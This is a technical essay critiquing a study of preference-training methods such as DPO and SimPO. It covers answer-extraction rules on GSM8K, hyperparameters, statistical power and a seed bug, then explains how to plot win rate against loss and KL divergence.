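GSM8K answers are numbers, but a program still has to find the right number in each response. Li used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program, and reports results under two rules. Strict matching accepts a number only if it follows a set phrase or marker. Flexible matching normally takes the last number in the response, wherever it appears. The main results use strict matching, but an appendix gives both scores for the 7B models:

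| Method | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) | Strict minus flexible (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 | +4.9 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 | −1.1 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 | −1.7 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 | −2.3 |
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 | −3.9 |

At 7B, SimPO leads SFT by 9.4 points under strict matching, or 124 of the 1,319 test problems. Under flexible matching, its lead shrinks to 0.7 points, or 9 problems, and it falls to fourth place, 4 points behind DPO. Part of the reversal between model sizes remains, since SFT is first at 1.5B and last at 7B under both rules. But under flexible matching, SimPO rises only from fifth place at 1.5B to fourth at 7B.

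Li recognises that format contributes to the reversal and attributes SimPO's +4.9 gap to exceptionally well-formatted answers. But good formatting alone can't produce a positive gap, because if the flexible rule extracted the answer correctly from every well-formatted response, the flexible score would be at least as high as the strict one. For at least 64 problems, SimPO's response must have had the right number after the marker while the flexible rule extracted something else.

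This could happen if a response continues after giving its answer. For example, if a response ended "The answer is 18. She earns this on each of the 7 days.", the strict rule would extract 18 and the flexible rule would extract 7. A model that has seen eight worked examples might also answer correctly and then start writing a ninth question, which would contain new numbers.

Neither score therefore cleanly measures mathematical ability. If the rules rarely give credit for a wrong answer, a model's true accuracy is at least the higher of its two scores. That minimum is 85.8% for SimPO, 85.0% for DPO and 80.3% for SFT. If the true values are close to these minimums, SimPO leads DPO by less than one point and leads SFT by about 5.5.

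Finding out requires reading the responses, and the quickest way is to read only those on which the two rules disagree. There are at least 64 of these for SimPO and 51 for SFT, few enough to read in an afternoon, and Li says the raw outputs are public. A reader could mark each one as a correct answer in the wrong format, a correct answer followed by extra text, or a wrong answer that happened to end with the right number. With corrected marks for both models, McNemar's test would then show whether a real difference remains.

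The same check changes the 3B results even more. Before any further training, the 3B model scored 10.69% under strict matching and 62.93% under flexible matching. At least 689 of its responses contained the right number in a form the strict rule rejected. A reader who saw only the strict score would think this model was far worse at arithmetic than the 1.5B model, which scored 31.16%.

Training appears to help or hurt depending on the scoring rule. SFT raised the 3B model's strict score from 10.69% to 18.04% but lowered its flexible score from 62.93% to 44.28%. The gap between the two scores shrank by 26 points, which Li describes as a partial repair of the formatting problem, but about 19 of those points came from the fall in the flexible score. DPO and SimPO also ended about 20 and 22 points below the starting model under flexible matching. The scores alone can't show whether training damaged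 the 3B model's arithmetic or changed its responses in a way that causes the flexible rule to score them incorrectly.

### SimPO's beta

Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 and its margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is common for DPO, but Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and note that 10 works better in some settings. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which uses SimPO to test ways of labelling preference data, reports trying $\beta$ values of 10 and 18.

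The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the lead in average log-probability per token that the chosen response needs over the rejected one to meet the margin. Li's settings give a ratio of 5, which is far above the usual range; the values that Meng and colleagues searched give ratios between 0.12 and 0.8. A ratio of 5 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected response's, on a geometric average, while a ratio of 0.8 requires them to be only 2.2 times as likely.

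The setting also affects which pairs drive training. Apart from a constant factor, a pair's influence on the weights is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's lead in average log-probability. For a pair in the wrong order ($d=-1$) and a pair in the right order ($d=1$), the values are:

| Settings | Influence at $d=-1$ | Influence at $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 0.95 | 0.27 |
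| $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training with the first settings concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong, while training with Li's settings gives almost as much weight to pairs that it already orders correctly. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses this effect and concludes that it makes SimPO's results highly sensitive to $\beta$ and makes a reliable value hard to choose.

Li defends the lack of tuning by saying that the 20-variant study used each method's published default settings, as most developers would. For SimPO, however, the only $\beta$ in the configuration tables is 0.1, far below the published range. The finding that SimPO does much worse than DPO at 1.5B therefore applies to SimPO at an unusual setting. The setting may not fully explain the result, since the same value gave the best strict score at 7B. A few runs at 1.5B with $\beta=2$ would help to settle this,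 and each would take about 14 minutes on one GPU.

### No significant winner and no difference

Li's second study trained 1.5B-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each, and tested them on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term and has no reference model, had the highest average, 53.9%. SimPO had the lowest, 38.2%, and was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes from this that changes to the loss function make a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

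Five runs per variant are far too few to support that conclusion. Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, and some would look significant by luck if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and gives a threshold of 0.26%. This protects against false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. With $n$ runs per variant and a standard deviation of $s$ points between runs, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

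$$\Delta\approx(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{0.8})\,s\,\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a threshold $\alpha$ of 0.26% they are 3.01 and 0.84. DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so

$$\Delta\approx(3.01+0.84)\times2.27\times\sqrt{2/5}\approx5.5\text{ points}.$$

Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Li estimated it from five runs, and allowing for that raises the detectable difference to between 7 and 8 points.

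Li states that the study had an 80% chance of detecting gains of one point or more, and equates this with an effect size of 0.8. An effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so with DPO's standard deviation, an effect size of 0.8 would be 1.8 points. Detecting a gain that large with 80% probability takes about 26 runs per variant, even without Li's correction to the threshold. Detecting a one-point gain with the correction would take about 150.

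The study could easily detect SimPO's 11.5-point deficit but would probably miss a real gain of four points. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. At the corrected threshold, the interval widens to about −2 to +10, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain large enough to matter to developers.

The same table also contains evidence that the variants differ. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the five-run averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those 18 had the same true accuracy, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. An analysis of variance gives $F\approx5.1$, where about 1.8 would be significant at the 5% level. Taken at face value, the results suggest that some variants are better than others, but five runs each are too few to tell reliably which of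 them beat DPO.

To argue that two algorithms are equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say one point, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. KTO's average was 0.7 points above DPO's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −2.5 to +3.9, so the comparison fails this test too.

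Li also treats some small differences as rankings. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, SimPO rose from last place to second among five of the 1.5B models, which Li presents as another reversal. But the five scores lie between 26.50% and 27.04%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

### Seeds that changed nothing

All these calculations assume that the five seeds produced five different training runs, but for many of the variants they may not have. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which decides the order of the training examples, has its own seed. This seed is 0 by default, and Li's code did not pass the run's seed to the sampler. Since the models also started from the same weights, runs with different seeds repeated the same updates. Li discovered the bug after the experiments and discloses it.

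In the 20-variant study, 12 variants ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests five copies of a single run. Yet accuracy varies between seeds for all 20 variants, with standard deviations of at least 0.6 points, and identical models with greedy decoding should give identical answers. Elsewhere in the paper, DPO at 1.5B scores exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. Li doesn't explain the variation in the larger study. If it arose during testing, the five results for each of those 12 variants come from one trained model measured five times. The tests would then compare individual models and wouldn't measure how much each algorithm's results vary from run to run.

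Li fixed the bug and reran five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SFT was still first and SimPO still last. IPO beat DPO with every seed, by 3.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Three seeds at one setting aren't much evidence, but the results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point.

The reruns also show how misleading a single run can be. At 1.5B, SimPO originally scored 43.4%, but the three new runs scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%. Li made no corrected reruns at 7B. The ±0.0 spread in the main table for SimPO and DPO at that size comes from the bug and does not measure how stable the methods are. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2 points, less than half of the drop from its original 1.5B score to the average of the new ones.

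Identical scores can be a sign of a mistake. At 0.5B, SFT and DPO both scored 33.97%, despite their different losses and data. At 3B, the original SFT runs scored 18.04% whether Li trained all the weights or used LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.90% both ways. These may be coincidences, but a mistake such as testing the same saved model twice would also produce identical scores. Comparing the saved responses line by line would show which it was. A researcher can confirm that seeds work by printing the first few training examples of two runs and checking that their order differs.

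Seeds matter just as much when studying individual prompts. Suppose models A and B have different results on 200 of 1,000 prompts, but two runs of A with different seeds already differ on 150. Most of the 200 differences might then be due to the seeds rather than the algorithms. With three runs of each model, a researcher can look for prompts on which all of A's runs succeed and all of B's fail, or the reverse. On a prompt where every run has a 50% chance of success, single runs of A and B would disagree half the time, but three runs of each would show this pattern only about 3% of the time.

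## Plotting win rate against the training loss

Preference training lowers a loss, but users want better responses. A plot of win rate against loss shows whether responses improve as the loss falls. If they always did, an evaluator could pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The plot also helps identify pairs of models whose individual responses are worth comparing.

### Building the plot

Each point on the plot represents one saved model. Its position depends on two numbers:

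1. The loss, averaged over a fixed set of preference pairs that none of the runs trained on. On training pairs, memorisation would look like progress.
2. The win rate against a fixed opponent, with the same prompts, judge and decoding settings for every model.

The initial model is a convenient opponent because every run then starts at the same point. The model wins half of its comparisons with itself, and its DPO loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). With loss on the horizontal axis and win rate on the vertical, a successful run moves left and up.

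Suppose algorithms A and B each save a checkpoint every 200 steps, and an evaluator tests them on 1,000 prompts (the figures are invented):

| Step | A: DPO loss | A: win rate (%) | B: DPO loss | B: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50 | 0.69 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 58 | 0.66 | 58 |
| 400 | 0.57 | 63 | 0.63 | 64 |
| 600 | 0.54 | 61 | 0.62 | 66 |
| 800 | 0.52 | 57 | 0.61 | 66 |

A's win rate peaks at step 400 and then falls, although its loss keeps improving. Choosing A's checkpoint by loss would select the step-800 model, whose win rate is six points below the peak. A at step 200 and B at step 600 have the same loss, but B's win rate is eight points higher. These two checkpoints are worth comparing prompt by prompt, because loss can't explain the gap in win rate.

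Each win rate needs an error bar. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) explains that the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard software treats every prompt as an independent sample. Without ties, the standard error is then $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$. For a win rate of 63%, that is 1.5 points with 1,000 prompts and 4.8 points with 100. This error reflects only the variation due to the choice of prompts, so an evaluator should also draw a separate line for each training seed. When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, McNemar's test is a better comparison than checking whether their error bars overlap.

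### One loss for every algorithm

Training losses from different algorithms usually can't be compared on the same axis. For the example pair in the first section, the same model had a DPO loss of 0.60, an IPO loss of 9 and a SimPO loss of 1.46. Even the losses of two DPO runs aren't comparable if their settings differ. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the DPO loss on that pair from 0.60 to 0.31 without any change to the model.

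*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) lists the final training losses of eight methods. DPO ended at 0.473 and SimPO at 1.046, although SimPO produced a much larger average gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses (40.76, against 1.88 for DPO). DMAPO, the paper's own method, ended at 0.037, but the paper warns that this low loss does not show that the method generalises.

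The solution is to choose one loss and calculate it for every model after training. The DPO loss is a practical choice because it needs only the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model and a shared reference model. It also works for models trained with SFT, SimPO or PPO. The evaluator has to use the same $\beta$, reference model and preference pairs for every model.

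Models trained with DPO tend to have an advantage on the loss axis, so a lower loss doesn't mean an algorithm is better. The plot shows the win rate each algorithm achieves at a given loss. Another option is the average reward minus the KL penalty, which requires a reward model and fresh responses from each policy.

### Two conditions for an evaluation

Putting win rate on the other axis also needs a justification. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from two conditions that an evaluation based on preference data should meet:

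- **Preference-consistency.** If there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give one response, the score must increase with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response.
- **Prevalence-consistency.** If a model behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be the same 70/30 average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

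An evaluation that violates the first condition could give a high score to a model that only writes dispreferred responses. One that violates the second would weight responses, prompts or opponents out of proportion to how often they occur.

Together, the conditions leave only one family of scores. The first fixes the score for each combination of a prompt and two responses, up to the choice of an increasing function $h$. Any real model, prompt set and opponent is a mixture of such combinations, so the second condition makes the overall score their weighted average:

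$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,h\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big].$$

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the average reward up to a constant. Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs is not in the family, because the model might almost never generate the responses in those pairs.

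The choice of $h$ can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A beats the opponent with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while model B beats it with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.25 on the rest. A has the higher win rate (60% to 57.5%), but B has the higher average log-odds (0.55 to 0.41) because log-odds give extra weight to near-certain wins. Zhang and Ranganath's result gives no reason to prefer either score.

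The second condition is also a choice. Someone who wants a model that does acceptably on every kind of prompt might reasonably score it on the kind it handles worst, instead of averaging over prompts. The result therefore shows that win rate is the natural *average* score for preference data, but not that an average is enough.

### Why a lower DPO loss can mean fewer wins

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why the DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls. First, offline training measures the loss on responses collected beforehand. A policy can rank those responses correctly while mostly generating worse ones that are not in the data.

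Fresh responses would fix that problem, but the loss would still not measure win rate. It compares the judge's preference probabilities with those implied by the policy's log-ratios. A policy can therefore lower its loss by more closely matching the judge's preferences between two mediocre responses, without writing the best response more often.

An example from the paper shows how this works. There is one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c. The judge prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds for a over c are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, which is a probability of 0.93. The starting model and two trained policies, here called P and Q, give the responses these probabilities:

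| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Policy P | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Policy Q | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

To find the win rates, first work out how often each response beats a random response from the starting model, counting identical responses as half a win:

- a: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.87
- b: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.50
- c: 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.41

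P's win rate is then 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.78 for Q, because Q writes the best response 80% of the time.

For the DPO loss, take $\beta=1$ and divide each policy probability by the starting model's. P's ratios are 1, 1.2 and 0.75, so its implied preference for a over b is 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.45. Q's ratios are 8, 0.002 and about 0.5. The loss on each pair is the cross-entropy between the judge's preference and the implied one, which is lowest when the two are equal:

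| Pair | Judge's preference | Implied by P | P's loss | Implied by Q | Q's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.9998 | 0.83 |
| a over c | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| b over c | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 3.31 |

We draw one response from the policy and one from the starting model, and weight each pair by how often it occurs. Identical responses have a loss of 0.69. P's overall loss is 0.69, just below the starting value, and Q's is 0.86. Q has the worse loss but wins far more often. Its largest error is on responses b and c, where it has nearly eliminated the slightly better one. This hardly affects its win rate because it usually writes response a.

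For this example, the paper prints win rates of 0.54 and 0.67 and losses of 0.51 and 0.78, which don't follow from the probabilities given. The printed losses equal the recalculated win rates, so the numbers may have the wrong labels. The order is the same with either set of figures.

Q's high loss could be justified, because DPO's objective penalises moving away from the reference model, and Q's KL divergence from the starting model is 1.52, compared with 0.02 for P. Zhang and Ranganath therefore give a second pair of policies. One gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and the other gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first has the better loss (0.59 against 0.64), but a lower win rate (0.69 against 0.71) and a slightly larger KL divergence (0.87 against 0.86). The differences are small, but they show that a better loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate or a smaller KL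 divergence.

To show that such cases are common among possible policies, Zhang and Ranganath drew random probabilities for a, b and c until they had 5,000 policies with a lower loss than the starting model. They then plotted win rate against loss. In many pairs of policies, the one with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. Two other plots, which use a uniform starting model, also contain many such pairs. Training doesn't pick policies at random, so the plots can't show how often a real run would move from one policy in such a pair to the other.

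### Ranking accuracy during DPO training

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had already found this pattern in a real training run. It studied ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs where the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy differs from whether DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model.

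They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at each checkpoint. While the weights were close to their starting values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. On a plot of win rate against loss, the run would first move up and left, then down and left.

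The same paper explains why the loss can fall a long way without changing many rankings. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is $c$ higher than for the chosen one, DPO reverses the ranking only when the loss on that pair reaches

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 when $c=10$, and to about 0.05 when $c=30$. In a Pythia run, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

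Finished models also rank pairs poorly. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four well-known preference-tuned models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when each log-probability was divided by the response's length. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would typically give 93% to 99% without the length adjustment. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and the fall in win rate supports that view.

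Their experiments on win rate used one model and one data set, so win rate may start to fall at a different point with other models or data. They suspect that widening the gap too far damages abilities the model learned in pretraining. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which both responses in a pair become less likely and probability moves to responses outside the data.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) later gave a theoretical explanation of how win rate can fall while the loss improves. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

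### Expected and observed win rates

If the DPO loss is an unreliable guide, an algorithm that optimises win rate directly might be better. RLHF does this under the Bradley–Terry model, because its average reward is the log-odds form of win rate. Zhang and Ranganath tested this by comparing the win rate each method should reach in theory with the one it reached in practice.

The theoretical value comes from the policy that would result from perfect training. For SFT on chosen responses, the expected win rate against the starting model is

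$$0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[q(x,y)\big],$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from the starting model. SFT can therefore improve a model only as far as some of its responses are better than others. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.017 and the expected win rate is 53%. RLHF and DPO share a target that would win 69% of the time with $\beta=1$ and nearly 87% as $\beta$ approaches zero.

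The experiments used Pythia 2.8B with two data sets, OpenAssistant conversations and Anthropic's prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model for each data set and used it to relabel the preference pairs. The same judge then compared each trained model's responses to 100 test prompts with the starting model's, so the training labels and the win rate reflected the same preferences.

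On OpenAssistant, SFT came close to its expected win rate, and so did DPO at larger values of $\beta$. RLHF fell well short, as did DPO at smaller values. To check whether errors in RLHF's reward model were responsible, Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the judge's own preferences. They also ran a version of RLHF that subtracts the reward of a response from the starting model. This subtraction doesn't change the best policy but makes the updates noisier. These are the observed win rates in per cent:

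| Data and method | $\beta=0.001$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, RLHF | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant, RLHF with subtraction | 60.7 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| OpenAssistant, judge's own preferences | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| HH, RLHF | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| HH, RLHF with subtraction | 51.8 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| HH, judge's own preferences | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |

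Training with perfect information about preferences gave a lower win rate than standard RLHF, which uses a learned reward model, in all eight comparisons. Noisier updates can't explain all of this, because RLHF with the subtraction also did better than perfect information in seven of the eight. At $\beta=0.001$ on HH, the two versions of RLHF have the same best policy, but their win rates were almost 19 points apart after training. These results suggest difficulties in training rather than a fault in the objective.

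The evidence on DPO is harder to interpret because Zhang and Ranganath appear to have chosen DPO checkpoints by validation loss, a practice they warn against on theoretical grounds. Choosing by win rate might have reduced DPO's shortfall at small $\beta$.

### Training loss among methods that optimise win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also tested whether training loss predicts win rate among methods that optimise win rate directly. They ran 72 settings, covering the two data sets, three choices of $h$, three ways of estimating preferences and four values of $\beta$. Lower training loss went with higher win rate (p ≈ 0.00008). For 72 points, that p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45, so loss accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in rank. The correlation is surprising because changing $h$ or $\beta$ also changes the scale of the loss.

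They found no significant relationship between win rate and $h$, $\beta$ or the method of estimating preferences, and concluded that successful optimisation matters more than the choice of objective. But their table of results suggests that $h$ matters within each data set. On HH, the ordinary win rate as the objective beat the logarithmic version in 11 of 12 matched settings, by 16 points on average. On OpenAssistant, the logarithmic version was ahead in 9 of 12, and combining the two data sets hides these opposite results.

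The test for $\beta$ also has a weakness, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, whereas the average win rate in the table peaks at $\beta=0.1$ on both data sets. It is 59.8% there, compared with 56.5% at the smallest value and 53.1% at the largest. With one run per setting, none of these patterns is certain, but they justify plotting each data set separately and marking the settings in different colours.

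### Two ways to lower the DPO loss

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, as Lambert explains, so a policy can lower it by making the chosen response more likely or by making both less likely. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained in these two ways.

In their ordinary DPO runs, the chosen responses became less likely during training. They therefore designed a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of the chosen response while keeping the rejected response's probability the same or lowering it. Any such step widens the gap and so lowers the DPO loss. They trained Mistral 7B with both methods on two sets of instruction-following data, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27. They tested four values of $\beta$ for DPO:

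| Method | Arena-Hard win rate, Magpie-Pro (%) | Arena-Hard win rate, Magpie-G27 (%) | WildBench rating, Magpie-Pro | WildBench rating, Magpie-G27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 18.5 | 30.0 | 1145.7 | 1144.6 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 23.4 | 27.7 | 1146.9 | 1144.9 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 22.4 | 27.0 | 1145.0 | 1148.7 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.02$ | 20.1 | 25.4 | 1141.7 | 1136.9 |
| DPO-PG | 19.6 | 24.0 | 1130.1 | 1130.1 |

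WildBench is a second test of general instruction-following, and its ratings work like chess ratings. DPO-PG scored below every DPO run on both WildBench and Arena-Hard, except that with the Magpie-Pro data it beat DPO with $\beta=0.2$ on Arena-Hard. DPO-PG did better than DPO overall on eight question-answering benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU.

Won and colleagues conclude that general instruction-following benefits from spreading probability over more responses, while factual questions benefit from concentrating it. The benchmark results fit this explanation but don't establish it. DPO had four chances to do well, while DPO-PG had one. Some of the gaps on Arena-Hard could also be due to chance, since a win rate near 25% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. The summary score for the question-answering tests depends only on how the methods rank, so a tiny lead counts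 as much as a large one.

The comparison also doesn't control for the models' final losses. An evaluator could find the checkpoint in each run where the DPO loss on the same held-out pairs is, for example, 0.60, and compare those two checkpoints on both kinds of benchmark. If the models still had opposite strengths, a difference in loss could not be the reason.

### When the judge or the prompts are in doubt

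DPO-PG looks worse on a plot made with Arena-Hard prompts and might look better on one made with factual questions. Zhang and Ranganath's result can't be used to choose between these plots because it takes the prompts, the opponent and the judge as given. If the judge favours long answers, a high win rate may only mean that the model writes long answers.

Zhang and Ranganath's judge agreed with the original labels on 68.8% of held-out comparisons. They also made its preferences more extreme, turning a 60% preference into one of about 88%. This is legitimate in an experiment where the judge defines what counts as better, but a 70% win rate under this judge might correspond to a much smaller lead with human judges.

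Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard, but they note that it is costly and can depend on who the raters are. They also cite several studies in which language-model judges failed to detect that a response had broken an instruction. An evaluator can check the plot by redrawing it with a second judge. If the win rate rises at a later checkpoint under one judge but falls under the other, the evaluator should read the responses on which the judges disagree.

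The mix of prompts can determine whether the win rate rises or falls as the loss improves, as well as which of two models ranks higher. In an invented example, the loss improves between two checkpoints. The win rate rises from 60% to 70% on open-ended prompts and falls from 55% to 40% on factual ones. The overall win rate then rises from 59% to 64% on a benchmark with 80% open-ended prompts, but falls from 56% to 46% on one with 20%. The evaluator should therefore plot a separate line for each kind of prompt.

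## Plotting win rate against reward and distance from the reference model

Plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence from the reference model shows how much each algorithm gains for the distance it moves the policy. RLHF and DPO both try to limit that distance, but a plot of win rate against loss doesn't show it. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence isn't necessarily an improvement. *AlphaDPO* (2024) applies the same principle to win rates.

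### Estimating the KL divergence

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires fresh samples. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Sample one response from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts.
2. Compute the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model.
3. Subtract the second from the first and average the differences over the prompts.

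This estimate is correct on average but noisy. For example, the policy in the first section that moved from a 50/50 split between two responses to 90/10 has a divergence of 0.37. A single sample gives an estimate of either ln 1.8 (0.59) or ln 0.2 (−1.61), and the average over 100 such prompts still has a standard error of 0.07.

A less noisy method calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. This is possible because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. For a one-token response, the method gives 0.37 every time. Estimates from longer responses still vary, because the sampled tokens determine which distributions come next. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this estimate never has higher variance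 than the simple one, and warns that some other estimators have unbounded variance.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already measured divergence this way, using 256 prompts for most models. Their printed formula inverts the ratio, which would make the divergence negative, but the procedure they describe is correct. Open-source RLHF libraries generally still use the simple estimate, according to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so a value copied from a training log is probably the noisier estimate.

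Published plots don't all use fresh samples. *AlphaDPO*, like Meng and colleagues, measures the divergence on responses from preference pairs.

### One curve per algorithm

A single trained model gives one point on the plot, and its position depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training as well as the algorithm. Suppose an evaluator trains algorithms A and B with three penalty strengths each (invented figures):

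| Penalty | A: KL divergence | A: win rate (%) | B: KL divergence | B: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 58 | 8 | 60 |
| Medium | 12 | 66 | 20 | 68 |
| Weak | 30 | 61 | 45 | 59 |

With the medium penalty, B's win rate is two percentage points higher than A's, but B has moved much further from the reference model. A straight line between B's first two plotted points gives it a win rate of about 63% at a divergence of 12, three percentage points behind A. At a divergence of 20, the same method gives A about 64%, four percentage points behind B. A is therefore better for a developer who wants to stay close to the reference model, while B has the higher peak win rate.

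Interpolation gives a win rate but no responses to read. A prompt-by-prompt comparison needs two saved models with nearly the same divergence, so saving checkpoints often helps. All the models on the plot must share the same reference model, since the divergence measures distance from that model only.

Many papers summarise a set of checkpoints by its Pareto frontier, the points that no other point beats on both axes. Extra runs can raise the frontier but never lower it, so equal tuning effort matters here too, and the evaluator should retest the frontier's checkpoints on new prompts.

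Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, is a useful baseline. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) gives its win rate against the reference model as N/(N+1) and an upper bound on its divergence of ln N − (N−1)/N. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time at a divergence of at most 0.64, and best-of-16 wins 94% of the time at a divergence of at most 1.84. These win rates use the same reward model to select and judge the responses, so another judge would probably give lower ones. Best-of-N takes a lot of compute to run, but an algorithm that needs a divergence of 10 to win 80% of the time by the same reward model is far from the best possible trade-off.

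### The sentiment frontier

Rafailov and colleagues included a reward–KL plot when they introduced DPO. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying both the preference labels and the true reward. They made 22 runs, varying $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO, and tested the models every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no reward-model errors to exploit, so its lower reward suggests a problem with optimisation.

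Amini and colleagues later ran a similar task and drew two plots, one with win rate and one with average reward. On the win-rate plot, DPO accounted for 42% of the points on the Pareto frontier and PPO for 4%. On the average-reward plot, DPO accounted for 10% and PPO for 33%.

The two measures can disagree, as win rate and average log-odds did in the previous section, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. Amini and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrastive loss may explain its pattern. Their comparison wasn't quite even, since DPO trained on six responses per prompt and PPO used a library's default settings.

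### Six losses with similar curves

In the sentiment task, the classifier's score is the true reward. In most other tasks, the algorithm optimises an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and too much optimisation makes the responses worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the usual pattern, which Gao and colleagues found in 2023: the true reward first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then falls. During the growth phase, raising the divergence from 0 to 4 gains as much reward as raising it from 4 to 16. The peak should depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, so curves from different amounts of preference data aren't directly comparable.

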